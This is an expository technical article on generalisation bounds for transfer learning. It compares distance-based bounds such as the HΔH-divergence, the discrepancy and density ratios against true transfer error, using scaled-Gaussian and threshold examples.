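# Generalisation bounds based on the distance between tasks, and what they imply for transfer across sequential tasks

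## Tasks, errors and what a transfer bound promises

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of when a rule fitted to a sample of data will also work on data outside that sample. Its central results are generalisation bounds, theorems that put an upper limit on a fitted rule's future error, given its error on the sample, the size of the sample and the richness of the family the rule came from. Most classical results assume that the sample and the future data follow the same distribution, so, as *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (2026) points out, they cannot explain or predict how well a model will do on data from a different distribution.

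Models are often used on data that differs from their training data. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a spam filter that is trained on an office mailbox and then mistakes private mail for spam on a home computer. Since the 2000s, theorists have proved bounds for this situation too. In the best-known family, the error on the new data is at most the error on the old data, plus a distance between the two distributions, plus some further terms. The distance can be so large that the bound carries no information, even where a model trained on one data set works well on the other. This can happen when one data set is just a copy of the other with every number multiplied by ten. The same bounds, with the same problem, appear in the theory of continual learning, where a model learns tasks one after another.

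### A linear rule and its errors

Suppose an engineer wants to predict how far the deck of a bridge moves from the readings of ten strain gauges. Each reading is a deviation from that gauge's normal value, so the readings average zero. We also assume they are independent and Gaussian, with variance 1. A linear rule multiplies each reading by a coefficient and adds the results, so its prediction is w·x for readings x and coefficients w. Suppose the deck's actual movement is β·x plus random noise of variance 1 from passing traffic, where the squares of the coefficients β sum to 1.

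The readings are the inputs and the movement is the label. A *task* is a distribution of inputs together with the rule, possibly noisy, that gives their labels. The *hypothesis class* is the set of predictors the learner chooses from, here all linear rules with ten coefficients. A *loss* measures the error of a single prediction. The usual loss for numbers is the squared loss, (prediction − label)². For yes-or-no questions, such as whether the deck will move more than a centimetre, it is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The *risk* of a predictor on a task is its expected loss on that task, and its *excess risk* is its risk minus the smallest risk attainable in the class on the same task. On the bridge the best rule is β. Its risk is 1, which comes entirely from noise, so a rule with risk 1.3 has excess risk 0.3.

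Nobody can compute the risk directly, because it depends on a distribution that nobody knows. What the engineer has is a number n of labelled records, the *sample size*, and the average loss on those records, the *empirical risk*. Least squares picks the coefficients that make the empirical risk smallest. For Gaussian inputs its expected excess risk has an exact value, which Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, uses as a benchmark:

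σ²d / (n − d − 1)

where d is the number of coefficients and σ² the variance of the noise. With ten gauges, noise of variance 1 and 10,000 records, this comes to about 0.001.

The size of the inputs does not appear in the formula. *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives a short derivation that explains why. For a given table of inputs X, the errors in the fitted coefficients have covariance σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹. If the inputs have covariance Σ, this averages to σ²Σ⁻¹/(n − d − 1). Excess risk weights those errors by Σ, so Σ cancels and the inputs matter only through their number, d. Readings that vary more widely give more precise coefficients, and this exactly offsets the larger numbers that the coefficients then multiply. An engineer who trained and predicted only in storms, with readings that varied ten times as widely, would also have an excess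 risk of 0.001.

Transfer breaks this cancellation. If all 10,000 records come from calm days and the engineer needs predictions for storms, the calm days are the *source* task, P, which supplies the training data, and the storms are the *target* task, Q, on which error counts. If the steel behaves in a storm as it does on a calm day, the distribution of inputs has changed but the rule from input to label has not. This is *covariate shift*, one of several kinds of shift that *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds* (2025) distinguishes. The errors in the calm-weather coefficients are as small as before, but the coefficients now multiply readings ten times as large. Because the prediction errors are squared, the excess risk grows a hundredfold, from 0.001 to 0.1. This is still small compared with the variance of the deck's own movement,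 which is now 100.

If the weather instead stays calm but a technician switches the gauges to a unit one tenth the size, the readings again come out ten times as large, with exactly the distribution they had in the storms. The deck moves no more than before, so the right coefficients are now β/10 and the old rule's predictions are ten times too large. Its risk is about 82, compared with 2 for always predicting zero. This is no longer covariate shift, because the rule from input to label has changed. Someone who saw only the readings could not tell the storm from the change of units.

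### A bound for a single task

The least-squares formula gives an average over samples, for one class and one loss. A generalisation bound usually covers any class of a given richness and holds with high probability. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, proves the simplest one. Take M predictors, a loss between 0 and 1, and n independent examples. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples, every predictor h among the M satisfies

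risk(h) ≤ empirical risk(h) + √( ln(M/δ) / 2n ).

For a predictor fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the true risk exceeds the empirical risk by more than t by e^(−2nt²). But the learner chooses after seeing the data, and one of many candidates may look good by luck. The probability that any of the M candidates has a gap this large is at most the sum of their individual bounds, M·e^(−2nt²). This bound holds for whichever one the learner picks. Setting it equal to δ and solving for t gives the square root, √(ln(M/δ)/(2n)).

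Alquier calculates the bound for 100 classifiers and 1,000 examples, of which the best classifier gets 26% wrong. With δ = 0.05, the square-root term is just under 0.062, so its true error rate is below 32.2% with probability at least 95%.

The guarantee covers only the task that supplied the examples. A transfer bound must add terms for the move from source to target. Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2* of a short course on transfer learning, separate these terms from what they label the "cost of learning from samples". More source data shrink the sampling term towards zero but leave the shift terms unchanged, however many calm-weather records the engineer has.

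### What the learner gets to see

How much a bound can guarantee depends on the data it is based on. *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (Adel, 2025) compares related fields by the data a learner has and the tasks it is tested on. The same two criteria divide the theory of transfer into four settings.

| Setting | Data the learner has | Where error counts |
|---|---|---|
| Domain adaptation | Labelled source data; from the target, unlabelled inputs at most | The target |
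| Transfer with target labels | Labelled source data and some labelled target data, usually far fewer | The target |
| Multi-task learning | Labelled data from all tasks at once | All the tasks |
| Continual learning | Tasks in order, with earlier data mostly gone | All tasks met so far |

The literature uses these terms more loosely than the table does. Redko and colleagues write "domain" where others write "task", and both they and Adel let a domain-adaptation learner have a few target labels. The theory, however, depends heavily on whether there are any target labels at all. In domain adaptation without target labels, the engineer has calm-weather records and many new readings ten times as wide, but cannot tell whether a storm or a technician produced them. Any guarantee must therefore assume something about the labels that the data cannot confirm.

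A few dozen target labels would settle the matter. They also let the learner ignore the source and fit a rule to the target data alone. Feng and Tian show that in classification, if the learner first estimates the distance and drops the source data when the estimate is too large, the shift adds at most about as much error as learning from the target labels alone would have left. A huge distance, which would make a bound in domain adaptation useless, then does almost no harm. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2024) write in *Help Me Help You* that theorists understand the setting without target labels much better than the one with them.

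Labels from every task do not remove the need for outside knowledge either. Hanneke and Xu (2026), in *When More Data Doesn't Help*, study a learner with labelled samples from many sources and a target. They make the favourable assumption that one classifier is the best in the class on every task, though some sources are more informative than others. They prove that a learner who has only the samples cannot in general match one who also knows which sources are useful, however large the sample from each task. The proof needs a number of tasks exponential in the sample size per task, so it does not rule out benefits from pooling three or four data sets. But a rate proved for a learner who knows how the tasks relate may be unattainable for one who has to learn this from the samples.

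In continual learning, tasks also arrive in order, and the model loses access to the data from earlier ones. *Forgetting* is the rise in a model's error on an earlier task caused by training on later ones, and *replay* is training on stored examples of earlier tasks along with the new data. *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* (Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network to imitate another network whose weights drifted slowly along a fixed path. It varied how finely that path was divided into tasks, while keeping the data stream and the total computation the same. With finer divisions, the network did worse on stretches of the path unlike the final task and better on stretches like it. A measured amount of forgetting, or a distance between consecutive tasks, therefore depends on how the experimenters divide the data into tasks as well as on the data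 itself.

Much of the later confusion about transfer bounds comes from comparing them across these settings. In a prominent case, *Recovery Guarantees for Continual Learning of Dependent Tasks* (Peng, Tadipatri and colleagues, 2026) contrasts its guarantee for replay with a 2009 bound for domain adaptation by Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh. When the inputs grow tenfold, the newer guarantee barely worsens, while the older bound worsens a great deal. But the replay learner has more labelled examples from every task than the model has parameters. In the bridge example, that would mean more than ten labelled storm records, enough to fit a rough storm rule without any calm-weather data. The 2009 bound is for a learner with no storm labels. Some of the difference between the two results therefore comes from the data each learner has, and only the rest can count against the distance.

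### When a bound is vacuous

Peng and colleagues call the older bound *vacuous* for inputs that differ only in scale. The word has a clear meaning when the loss is bounded. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so an upper bound above 1 excludes nothing. Alquier's example is a small neural network with about a million weights, each either −1 or +1, trained on 10,000 images. There are 2 to the power 1,000,100 such networks. With M equal to this number, the square-root term in the single-task bound is about 5.9 (the tutorial prints 13.58, which does not follow from its own formula). The network may still classify very well. Bringing the term below 1 would take about 350,000 images, and even then a bound of 0.9 would be of little use for a yes-or-no question, where a coin toss is wrong half the time.

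Squared loss has no maximum, so no fixed number marks where a bound stops being informative, and Peng and colleagues do not give one. A natural baseline is the risk of always predicting zero, which requires no data or learning. On the bridge, if the readings grow by a factor of s, this risk is s² + 1, which is 2 on calm days (s = 1) and 101 in storms with s = 10. A bound on the storm risk is vacuous if it exceeds 101.

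The distance in the 2009 bound is the *discrepancy*, the largest change, from source to target, in the expected loss between any two predictors of the class. For Gaussian inputs that differ by a factor s, Peng and colleagues calculate it as (s² − 1) times the squared diameter of the set of coefficients. If the engineer allows every coefficient vector of length at most 1, the diameter is 2, and the discrepancy at s = 10 is 99 × 4 = 396. This is a problem because 396 is almost four times the yardstick of 101, even before the bound adds its other terms. The growth with s² is not itself a problem, since the yardstick grows at the same rate.

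The calm-weather rule has a risk of only 1.1 in the storm. After the technician's change of units, the discrepancy is again 396, but the rule is useless. A large distance between two tasks therefore doesn't show whether transfer will fail or whether the bound is just too loose to guarantee that it works.

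## Bounds that add a distance between tasks to the error (2004 to 2012)

The distance in these bounds comes from work on a different problem, detecting change in a stream of data. Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke (2004), in *Detecting Change in Data Streams*, give the example of a factory that measures the strength of its metal beams. Even if the share of defective beams stays the same, a shift in the distribution of strengths can be an early sign of trouble. Their algorithm compares a reference window of older measurements with a window of the latest ones, and reports a change when a distance between the two samples exceeds a threshold. They wanted a distance that would give few false alarms and few missed changes, without assuming that the data follow a known form such as a Gaussian.

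### Why total variation would not do

The obvious candidate is *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = sup |P(A) − Q(A)|, over all events A.

Here sup (supremum) means the largest value, or the limit the values approach if there is no largest one. Total variation is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same input. Many papers double it and call it the L1 distance.

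Kifer and colleagues rejected total variation as too sensitive. Two distributions of real numbers that differ only on numbers whose ninth decimal is 5 can have a total variation of 0.1, though hardly any user would care about the difference. Total variation is also impossible to estimate reliably. For data with n possible values, any test that uses a sample smaller than about n^(2/3) will fail to distinguish some pairs of distributions that are far apart in total variation. Real numbers have infinitely many possible values, so no sample size is enough for every pair.

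They solved this by comparing the two distributions only on a chosen collection of events, such as all intervals. They defined the A-distance as twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event in the collection. The sample size needed to estimate it depends on how rich the collection is. Richness is usually measured by the *VC dimension*, the largest number of points from which the collection can pick out every possible subset. The half-lines "all numbers below t" have VC dimension 1, because no such half-line contains the larger of two points without the smaller. If the VC dimension is finite, the sample size needed does not depend on the number of possible values.

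### From change detection to domain adaptation

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues applied the A-distance to transfer in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006). They trained a program to mark words as nouns, verbs and so on, using about 2,500 labelled words from the Wall Street Journal, and then applied it to biomedical abstracts, for which they had plenty of text but no training labels. To measure the distance between the two kinds of text, they compared them only on the sets of inputs for which some predictor in the hypothesis class answers yes. Their bound on the target error is the sum of the source error, this distance, the joint error and a sampling term.

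The proof has a gap because it uses the sets on which two predictors disagree, and the class may contain no predictor that answers yes on exactly such a set. For example, suppose the inputs are numbered 1 to 4, and the source produces 1 and 4 with equal probability, while the target produces 2 and 3 with equal probability. The class has two predictors, one that answers yes on 1 and 2 and one that answers yes on 1 and 3. Both yes-sets have probability ½ on both tasks, so the 2006 distance is zero. If the first predictor is the true rule, the second makes no mistakes on the source, and the joint error is also zero. With enough source data, the bound on the second predictor's target error is then near zero, but that predictor is wrong on every target input.

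Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, measure the distance on the disagreement sets instead. Write P(h ≠ h′) for the probability that two predictors give different answers on a source input, and Q(h ≠ h′) for the same probability on the target. The *HΔH-divergence* is

d(P, Q) = 2 sup |P(h ≠ h′) − Q(h ≠ h′)|, over all pairs h, h′ in the class.

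In the four-point example it takes its largest possible value, 2.

### The proof, line by line

The source risk of a predictor h is P(h ≠ y), where y is the label, and its target risk is Q(h ≠ y). The proof rests on the triangle inequality. If h differs from the label on some input, then any other predictor g must differ there from h or from the label. Let g be the predictor with the smallest sum of source and target risk. That smallest sum is the *joint error*, λ. On the target, the triangle inequality gives

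Q(h ≠ y) ≤ Q(g ≠ y) + Q(h ≠ g).

The last term involves target inputs but no labels. The proof rewrites it as the same disagreement on the source, plus a correction:

Q(h ≠ g) = P(h ≠ g) + [ Q(h ≠ g) − P(h ≠ g) ].

Nobody without target labels knows g, and the bound has to hold for whichever h the learner picks. The proof therefore replaces the correction by the largest value it could have for any two predictors in the class, which is half the divergence:

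Q(h ≠ g) ≤ P(h ≠ g) + ½ d(P, Q).

The triangle inequality on the source then brings the labels back in:

P(h ≠ g) ≤ P(h ≠ y) + P(g ≠ y).

Adding everything up, the two risks of g combine into λ:

Q(h ≠ y) ≤ P(h ≠ y) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ.

By the distance bound, target risk is at most the source risk plus half the HΔH-divergence plus the joint error, λ. A learner can estimate the source risk from labelled source data and the divergence from unlabelled inputs. Estimating λ requires target labels, and Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough of them would not need to adapt a source classifier. They left λ out of their experiments on product reviews because they expected a single good classifier to exist for all products, since praise and complaints use many of the same words whatever the product. In the bridge example, λ is the only one of the three terms that differs between the storm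 and the technician's change of units.

Enlarging the class of predictors can lower λ, but it can also raise the divergence. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* that a distance of this kind is zero for any two distributions if the class contains only the predictors "always yes" and "always no". But if half the labels on each task are yes, both predictors are wrong half the time on both tasks, so λ is 1 and the bound is vacuous. At the other extreme, the class of all possible predictors has the smallest λ, but its distance is total variation again.

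### What the supremum and the addition cost

The bound can be so large because the proof takes a supremum over all pairs of predictors, although only the pair h and g matters, and then adds the result to the source risk. A small example in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) illustrates both choices. The inputs are numbers, and each predictor in the class outputs yes above a threshold t. Source inputs are uniform between 0 and 2, target inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the true threshold is ½ on both tasks, without noise.

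Suppose a learner picks the threshold 0.52 from source data. It misclassifies the points between 0.50 and 0.52, which make up 1% of the source and 2% of the target. Here g is the true threshold, so λ is zero and the correction in the proof is 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01.

If one threshold is fixed at the truth and the other, t, varies, the gap between target and source risk is largest at t = 1, where the target risk is ½ and the source risk is ¼, so the distance is ¼. (The paper prints this threshold as ½, where both risks are zero.) Hanneke and Kpotufe define the distance with one predictor fixed at the truth, but the proof above has to let both vary because g is unknown. Thresholds at 0 and 1 disagree on every target input and on half the source inputs, so half the divergence is ½. The bound for the learner's threshold is then 0.01 + ½ = 0.51, which is worse than random guessing, while its true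 target error is 0.02. The two thresholds that determine this distance are each wrong on a quarter of the source inputs, so a few dozen source examples would rule both out.

More source data does not fix this, because the bound adds the distance to the source risk. As the data grows, the learned threshold approaches ½, and both risks and the gap between them shrink to zero. The supremum stays the same because it does not depend on the data or on h. For every threshold between 0 and 1, the target risk is exactly twice the source risk, so a bound that multiplied the source risk by 2 would give the correct 0.02 here and would fall to zero with more data. Hanneke and Kpotufe object that adding the distance makes transfer to zero error look impossible whenever the distance is not negligible. Their own measure, the transfer exponent, is built on multiplication instead.

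Adding the distance to the error also affects practical advice. For learners who have some target labels, Ben-David and colleagues proved a bound for training on a weighted mix of source and target errors, and found the weights that minimise it. Source data can never bring the bound below the distance, so once the learner has enough target labels, the best weight on the source is zero. With values chosen to resemble their product reviews, this happens at about 3,130 labels, even with infinite source data. In the threshold example, ignoring the source data would be bad advice, because infinite source data determine the true threshold exactly and 3,130 target labels only approximate it.

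### Estimating the divergence with a classifier

To estimate a distance of this kind, one can train a classifier to guess which task an input came from. Take equal numbers of source and target inputs, and let A be the set on which the classifier guesses "source". It is wrong on source inputs outside A and on target inputs inside A, so its error rate is

err = ½(1 − P(A)) + ½Q(A) = ½ − ½(P(A) − Q(A)).

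Rearranging gives P(A) − Q(A) = 1 − 2·err, so the classifier with the lowest error gives the largest difference. Ben-David and colleagues showed in 2006 that the distance over the sets that the class can define is 2(1 − 2·err), where err is that lowest error. The distance ranges from 0, when the best classifier is right only half the time, to 2, when it is always right. For the HΔH-divergence, the classifier has to come from the larger class of all disagreements between two predictors.

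They tried this on the newspaper text and the biomedical abstracts, with three ways of turning words into numbers:

| Representation | Training loss on the source | Estimated distance | Tagging error on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features, about 3 million | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random projection to 200 numbers | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning, 200 numbers | 0.07 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

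Structural correspondence learning represents words by how often they occur with words common in both kinds of text. A linear classifier could tell the two kinds of text apart with about 5% error using the original features, but with about 45% error using this method. The random projection made them almost as hard to separate, but it discarded information the tagger needed. The results agree with the bound because the best representation had both a low source loss and a small distance. However, three representations are weak evidence, and the original features had less than half the tagging error of the random projection despite having by far the largest distance.

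This estimate of the distance can be too small, whereas an upper bound on target risk needs an upper bound on the distance. Finding the linear classifier with the lowest error is computationally intractable in general, so in practice researchers train one that is merely good. Its error is at least the minimum, and a higher error gives a smaller estimated distance. In their 2009 paper, Ben-David and colleagues state that their estimate is only a lower bound on the divergence.

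They also had too little data for the bound to mean anything numerically. Their linear classifiers had VC dimension 1,601, and they had 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled reviews per product category. With VC dimension D and m unlabelled inputs from each task, the theorem adds

4√( (2D ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m )

for the error in estimating the divergence. For 5,000 reviews this comes to about 10, so the bound is vacuous. They used the bound for comparisons instead. Classifiers trained on reviews of other products did worse on clothing reviews when the estimated distance was larger.

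### Other losses

The HΔH-divergence only works for yes-or-no questions. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, wanted bounds for regression as well, and replaced disagreement with the expected loss between two predictors:

disc(P, Q) = sup | E_P[loss(h(x), h′(x))] − E_Q[loss(h(x), h′(x))] |, over all pairs h, h′ in the class,

where E_P and E_Q are averages over source and target inputs. This is the discrepancy from the bridge example. For the 0-1 loss it equals half the HΔH-divergence. When the loss is bounded and the class is not too rich, a learner can estimate it from unlabelled samples.

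They also changed the route through the triangle inequality. Instead of a single compromise predictor g, they used two, the best one on the source and the best one on the target. Their bound on the target risk of h has four terms:

- the target risk of the best target predictor
- the expected loss, on the source, between h and the best source predictor
- the expected loss, on the source, between the two best predictors
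- the discrepancy.

The new bound can be much tighter. In an extreme case they discuss, the class has only one predictor and both tasks have the same labelling rule. If that predictor is wrong 20% of the time on both tasks, the new bound is 0.2 plus the discrepancy, while the bound with λ includes the same error three times and is 0.6 plus the discrepancy. Neither bound is always smaller. Both add the same discrepancy, which is still a supremum over all pairs of predictors.

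Either proof requires a loss that obeys the triangle inequality, and squared loss does not. Between the predictions 0 and 2 the squared loss is 4, but going by way of 1 it is only 1 + 1 = 2. Feng and Tian list squared loss among the examples of losses that satisfy the inequality, which is a mistake. What does hold is a weaker version. Crammer, Kearns and Wortman (2008), in *Learning from Multiple Sources*, prove that for regression the direct loss is at most twice the sum of the two intermediate losses. The derivation of the distance bound uses the inequality once on the target and once on the source, so the factors multiply:

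target risk of h ≤ 4 × source risk of h + 2 disc(P, Q) + 2 × target risk of g + 4 × source risk of g.

For the bridge, this bound would double the discrepancy between calm days and storms, from 396 to 792. It also multiplies the source risk by 4, and that risk includes noise that more data cannot remove.

Mansour and colleagues avoided these factors by asking a different question about squared loss. They compared a predictor trained on the source with the one that the same algorithm would have produced from labelled target data. The algorithm has to penalise large coefficients, as ridge regression does. If the labelling rule is the same on the source sample and the class contains the true target rule, the losses of the two predictors at any single input differ by at most

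κσ√( disc / μ ),

where μ is the weight of the penalty, κ limits the size of the inputs and σ is a limit on how steeply the loss changes. The discrepancy here is the one between the two samples. It enters under a square root, and a heavier penalty reduces its effect, though a heavy penalty can also make both predictors poor. The theorem requires bounded inputs and, for squared loss, bounded outputs, so it does not cover Gaussian readings directly.

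### Comparing risks directly

Three years later Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012), in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, needed a distance for data whose distribution changes a little at every step, as in spam filtering or financial forecasting. Earlier bounds for such drifting data used the L1 distance. They objected to it on much the same grounds as before: it can be large when learning is easy, it ignores the loss and the hypothesis class, and nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples. They proposed the *Y-discrepancy*, the largest difference between the source and target risks of a single predictor:

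disc_Y(P, Q) = sup |risk on Q of h − risk on P of h|, over all h in the class.

This definition directly implies that target risk is at most source risk plus the Y-discrepancy. The bound has no λ and does not use the triangle inequality, so it holds for squared loss without extra factors. However, the Y-discrepancy depends on the target labels, so a learner without target labels cannot estimate it. If both tasks have the same noise-free rule and that rule belongs to the class, the Y-discrepancy is at most the discrepancy, because it compares every predictor only with the true rule, while the discrepancy compares every pair of predictors. In the threshold example, the Y-discrepancy is ¼ and the discrepancy is ½.

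Mohri and Muñoz Medina call their bound tight because some predictor in the class has a gap between its two risks equal to the Y-discrepancy, or arbitrarily close to it. But the learner may choose a different predictor. In the threshold example, the gap reaches ¼ at thresholds such as 0 and 1, but is 0.01 at the learned threshold of 0.52. The supremum over the class can therefore be 25 times the learned predictor's gap, even when the target labels are fully known.

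### Distances that ignore the hypothesis class

Other distances compare the two input distributions without using a hypothesis class. In the table, p and q are the densities of the source and target inputs, and the *density ratio* q(x)/p(x) is how much more likely an input is under the target than under the source. All the bounds assume covariate shift. The last column gives each distance in the threshold example.

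| Distance | Definition | How it enters a bound | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Largest difference in the probability of any event | Added to the source risk, times M if the loss ranges from 0 to M | ½ |
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence | Average of ln(q/p) over target inputs | Added as √(KL/2), which is never less than the total variation (again times M) | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| Rényi divergence D of order α > 1 | ln of the source average of (q/p)^α, divided by α − 1 | Multiplies: for losses up to 1, target risk ≤ (e^D × source risk)^((α−1)/α) | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |
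| Largest density ratio C | Supremum of q/p | Multiplies: target risk ≤ C × source risk | 2 |
| Wasserstein distance | Smallest average distance over which one must move probability to turn P into Q | Added, times L, if the expected loss at an input changes by at most L per unit of distance | ½ |

The Wasserstein distance gives no bound for thresholds, because the 0-1 loss jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point and so has no finite L. Total variation gives the same ½ as the discrepancy, so taking the class into account does not tighten the bound here. The two distributions differ most on the interval from 0 to 1, and two thresholds can disagree on exactly that interval.

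Most bounds in the literature add the distance between tasks to the source error. In their survey's list of learning bounds, Redko and colleagues mark more than a dozen entries as adding the distance and only three as multiplying the source error by it, including the bounds that use the Rényi divergence.

### Multiplying by the density ratio

The simplest multiplicative bound comes from a *change of measure*, which rewrites an average over target inputs as a weighted average over source inputs. Under covariate shift the expected loss ℓ(x) of a predictor at an input x is the same on both tasks. Therefore

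target risk = ∫ ℓ(x) q(x) dx = ∫ ℓ(x) · (q(x)/p(x)) · p(x) dx ≤ C × source risk,

where C is the largest density ratio. The proof takes a supremum too, but over inputs instead of predictors, and what it bounds is a ratio. In the threshold example C is 2, and the bound for the learned threshold is 0.02, its exact target risk.

With noisy labels, C multiplies the noise as well. If even the best predictor is wrong 10% of the time and C is 5, the bound is at least 50% however much source data the learner has. Bounding excess risk instead avoids this, and Hanneke and Kpotufe note in *Help Me Help You* that C can serve as the constant there too. The same argument works if the best predictor in the class makes the best possible prediction at every input, because the excess loss is then never negative at any input and its integral still grows by at most a factor of C.

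This bound is useless if the target produces even one kind of input that the source never does, because C is then infinite. If the two tasks in the threshold example are exchanged, the source is uniform between 0 and 1 and the target between 0 and 2, so half the target inputs lie where the learner has seen no data. Yet a learned threshold of 0.52 has a source risk of 0.02 and a target risk of only 0.01, because every threshold below 1 gives the right answer on all inputs above 1. The density ratio doesn't reflect this because it doesn't depend on the class. Hanneke and Kpotufe make the same criticism of KL and Rényi divergences, which can be sensitive to small differences in where the two tasks' inputs lie even when those differences are irrelevant to the class.

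The discrepancy is symmetric, so it is still ½ after the exchange. The ratio can also be infinite even when every target input is possible under the source. On the bridge, for example, a reading's density in a storm divided by its density on a calm day grows without limit as the reading gets larger.

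## Two Gaussians that differ only in scale, put through each distance

For the bridge's calm days and storms, we can calculate most of these distances exactly and compare them with the true loss from transfer. The pair of Gaussians and the discrepancy between them come from Peng and colleagues. Unless credited to a paper, the other figures below for scaled and shifted Gaussians are new calculations from the definitions.

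The calm-day inputs follow N(0, I), where I is the identity matrix, and the storm inputs follow N(0, s²I). As before, the true rule β has length 1, the noise has variance 1, and the class contains every coefficient vector of length at most 1.

### The discrepancy and the true error

Take two rules w and w′, and let u = w − w′. Their predictions differ by u·x, so their expected squared difference is |u|² on the source and s²|u|² on the target. The change from source to target is (s² − 1)|u|². It is largest for two opposite vectors of length 1, where |u| = 2:

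disc = (s² − 1) × 2² = 396 for s = 10.

For linear rules with weight vectors of length at most 1, the algebra in Mansour and colleagues shows that the discrepancy between any two input distributions is four times the largest difference in their mean squared input along any single direction. Here that difference is 99 in every direction, so the discrepancy is 396 regardless of the number of gauges.

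Now let w′ be the true rule β. Then |u|² is the source excess risk of w, and s²|u|² is its target excess risk. For every linear rule, therefore,

target excess risk = s² × source excess risk.

The discrepancy gives a different statement about the same two quantities:

target excess risk ≤ source excess risk + 396.

Mansour and colleagues state this bound for any class that contains the true rule. It follows directly from the definition of the discrepancy, so the extra factors of 2 and 4 for squared loss do not arise. Both statements assume a linear rule that is the same on both tasks, and neither uses any target labels. For least squares with ten gauges they give:

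| Calm-weather records | Source excess risk | True target excess risk | Bound with the discrepancy added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.11 | 11 | 396.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 396.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 396.0 |

(Least squares sometimes returns coefficients slightly longer than 1, which lie outside the class. Shortening them to length 1 never moves them further from β, so the bound covers the shortened rule.)

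The bound becomes vacuous long before s reaches 10. Always predicting zero has a target excess risk of s², and the discrepancy, 4(s² − 1), exceeds this once the target readings are about 15% wider than the source readings. Changing the units of the coefficients does not help, because halving both β and the radius of the class reduces both the discrepancy and the risk of predicting zero to a quarter. The Y-discrepancy compares each predictor only with the truth, but it is no smaller because the class contains −β, which is at distance 2 from β.

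### An added penalty and a multiplied one

A learner with no target data cannot avoid the factor s². Mourtada proved that no method of fitting a linear rule has a smaller worst-case excess risk than least squares, whatever the distribution of the inputs. Suppose some method had a worst-case excess risk below 0.1 in the storm. Its worst-case excess risk on calm days would be a hundredth of that, so it would beat least squares there, which Mourtada's result rules out. Unlabelled storm readings would not help, because they give information about s but none about β.

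Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove a similar result for a broad family of models that includes logistic regression. They study maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed labels most probable and which amounts to least squares when the noise is Gaussian. Fitted to source data alone, it has a target excess risk of order

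Tr(F_T F_S⁻¹) / n,

and no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. F_S and F_T are the Fisher information matrices, which measure how much one labelled example from the source or the target reveals about the parameters, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. On the bridge these matrices are I and s²I, so the expression is s²d/n, or 0.1 for 10,000 records.

The engineer would need almost a million calm-weather records to predict storms as well as with 10,000 storm records. About 111 storm records would be as useful as 10,000 calm ones.

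The constant 396 is the artefact, and no amount of source data removes it. With a million records, the bound is about 400,000 times the true excess risk. The multiplied penalty also grows with s², but it applies to an error that shrinks with more data, whereas the discrepancy adds the same penalty for every rule, based on the distance between β and −β, however much data there is.

If the engineer trains in storms and predicts on calm days, the target excess risk is a hundredth of the source excess risk, or 0.00001 for 10,000 records. The discrepancy is still 396, although always predicting zero now has an excess risk of only 1. Compared with the excess risk of always predicting zero, the bound is worse in this direction, where transfer reduces the error. Hanneke and Kpotufe argue that a symmetric distance can therefore be a poor measure of transfer.

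Some losses persist however much source data there is. Suppose there is one gauge, and the steel responds slightly non-linearly, so the deck moves by x + 0.001x³ plus noise. The best linear coefficient is 1.003 on calm days and 1.3 in storms. On calm days the engineer would hardly notice the cubic term, which adds only 0.000006 to the risk of the best linear rule. In storms, the calm-weather coefficient has an excess risk of 100 × 0.297², or about 8.8, and more calm-weather records will not reduce it. This is still covariate shift, but the class of linear rules no longer contains the true rule. A bound that covers this case needs a term that does not vanish as the amount of source data grows.

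Ge and colleagues show that ordinary maximum likelihood is no longer optimal when the model is wrong in this way. Weighting the source examples by the density ratio can then be optimal in the worst case, but their guarantee requires a bounded ratio, and the ratio between these two Gaussians is unbounded.

### The other distances at s = 10

| Distance | One gauge | Ten gauges |
|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy | 396 | 396 |
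| KL divergence, averaged over target inputs | 47.2 | 472 |
| KL divergence, averaged over source inputs | 1.8 | 18.1 |
| Total variation | 0.80 | 0.999994 |
| Wasserstein-2 distance | 9 | 28.5 |
| Largest density ratio | infinite | infinite |
| Second moment of the density ratio on the source | infinite | infinite |
| *True factor on excess risk* | *100* | *100* |

For d gauges, the KL divergence is (d/2)(s² − 1 − ln s²) when averaged over the target and (d/2)(1/s² − 1 + ln s²) when averaged over the source. Devroye, Mehrabian and Reddad (2018), in *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians*, give the formula with the two directions swapped. This does not affect their main result, because total variation is symmetric.

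For one gauge, the two densities cross at readings of about ±2.16. A calm-weather reading falls between these points with probability 0.97 and a storm reading with probability 0.17, so the total variation distance is 0.80.

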